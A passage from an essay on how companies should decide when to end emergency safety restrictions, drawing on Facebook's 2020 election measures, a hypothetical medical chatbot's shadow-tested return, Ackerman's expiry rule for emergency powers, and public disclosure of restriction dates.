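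The best evidence on effects comes from González-Bailón and colleagues (2024), who tracked about a billion Facebook posts. Posts that fact-checkers had rated false and that users had shared at least 100 times averaged 770 shares before 9 October. The average fell to 495 when many measures were in force and rose to 572 between 10 December and the end of the year, after Facebook had lifted many of them. Over those last two periods, the average for all political posts fell from 674 to 583, so the rise for false posts doesn't simply reflect more sharing of political news.

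An increase of about 16% suggests the measures had been working. But this was not an experiment, and Facebook seems to have made other, undisclosed changes. David Lazer, who worked on the study, told Northeastern Global News that the measures had "pretty dramatic effects" but that nobody could say which ones had mattered.

More sharing of false posts doesn't by itself explain a riot. Users had created 321 Stop the Steal groups by the end of November, before Facebook lifted most of the measures for which dates are public, so lifting those measures can't explain that growth. Keeping them might not have prevented the riot.

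The timing is still hard to defend. The losing candidate was contesting the result, and everyone knew when Congress would meet. In early December Facebook's leaders discussed a senator's request to keep the measures until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January, but they considered the measures suitable only for national events. Waiting until the inauguration would have slowed growth and hidden some harmless posts. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) explains that Facebook had to act on its software's less confident guesses to catch most of the harmful posts. Even so, accepting these drawbacks for six more weeks seems reasonable when the company couldn't tell whether the danger had passed.

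### Written conditions and a staged return

A company should write its exit conditions when it enters safe mode or soon afterwards, before pressure to restart builds. The conditions should name who will decide and what evidence that person needs. They must not be conditions that the restriction alone can meet, as it could at Facebook and as it would for the chatbot if the company just waited for complaints to stop.

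The company could begin the chatbot's return with a shadow test, in which the repaired model drafts an answer to every real question about chest pain but users see only the prepared message. If one draft in 200 is still dangerous, the company needs about 600 drafts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one. Collecting them takes ten hours at 60 questions an hour, and reading them takes ten hours of doctors' time at a minute per draft.

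If the company instead restored the answers for 5% of users straight away, it would get only three questions an hour. Collecting 600 answers would take more than eight days, and on average three people would receive dangerous advice. A small release is still worthwhile after the shadow test, because the company can't learn from drafts what happens when users reply. The company can then widen the release in stages, as the government did with access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

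If it took six hours for anyone to notice the bad advice the first time, each stage should last longer than six hours. The company should keep the fallback ready until the product is fully restored, so that the engineer doesn't have to rebuild it if the fault comes back.

### Should a restriction expire?

Restrictions can also last too long. A month after a product stops answering medical questions, the engineers have moved on to other work, and nobody may be responsible for restoring those answers. An end date for the restriction would force the company to act, but it might also bring the danger back.

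In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a strict expiry rule for government emergency powers. He feared that powers granted after a terrorist attack would become permanent. The executive could act alone for only a week or two, after which a simple majority of the legislature could extend the powers for two or three months. Renewal would then need 60% of the vote, then 70%, then 80%, with a new vote about every two months, so a smaller minority could end the powers as the emergency went on.

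The proposal makes sense for emergency powers because people regain their ordinary protections when those powers lapse, whereas they would lose a protection if a chatbot's medical restriction lapsed. The growing majorities would make this worse by letting a minority end the restriction. On a committee of five, an 80% rule requires four votes to keep it, so two members could end it. If those two run the product's sales and marketing, the people with the most to gain from a restart would control the decision.

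Ackerman's rule suits the extra powers that a company gives itself during an incident. For instance, investigators may need to read users' private conversations to find out who received bad advice. Their permission to do so should end after a few days unless an independent panel renews it, and each renewal should need the support of a larger share of the panel than the last. If the panel never meets, the investigators lose access.

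A safety restriction should stay in place when its date arrives, but the company should have to decide again whether to keep it. The company can borrow Ackerman's idea of a rising standard by requiring a more independent decision-maker each time. The safety officer might decide after three days, the chief executive after two weeks and an outside reviewer after two months. Each would need to explain in writing why the product wasn't ready, what work remained and who was doing it. The intervals should be shorter if users are suffering without the product.

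Instead of lifting or renewing an emergency restriction, a company can replace it with a narrower, lasting one. In November 2020 Facebook began showing posts less often if its software classified them as hate speech with at least 50% confidence. On 9 December it raised the threshold to 70% and made the measure permanent. The lasting version of a restriction should go through normal review because there is no longer any hurry.

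Some measures that restrict the product also increase the company's power over its users. Facebook's measures reduced incitement but also gave the company more influence over what people read about a disputed election. The incitement could return if such measures expire automatically, but a company that can renew them indefinitely could quietly suppress views it dislikes. An outside reviewer should decide on such measures much earlier, perhaps within a week, and should see which posts the company has hidden.

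### A public account

Four years after the election, Jackson, who helped write the leaked memo, noted that the public had descriptions of only 12 of Facebook's 63 measures. González-Bailón and colleagues asked the company for more details but did not get them.

This secrecy also made research harder to interpret. A 2023 experiment in the journal Science compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the usual feed, which some readers counted in favour of Facebook's algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the emergency measures had changed the usual feed during the experiment. In a different dataset, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower in the months when the measures may have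 applied. The original researchers stood by their results. If Facebook had published the dates of its measures, both teams could have accounted for them.

OpenAI has been more open about its pauses. Three weeks after the second restart, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new containment and red-teaming results. But Business Standard reports that the company didn't answer when asked what date its two-week summer slowdown began. Without that date, outsiders can't tell how long the affected training continued after the break-in.

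A useful account gives the dates the product entered and left safe mode, the conditions for leaving, the evidence that the company met them, and any restrictions still in force. For the chatbot, it should also include roughly when the bad advice began and ended, so that people who asked about chest pain on Friday evening know to ask a doctor.
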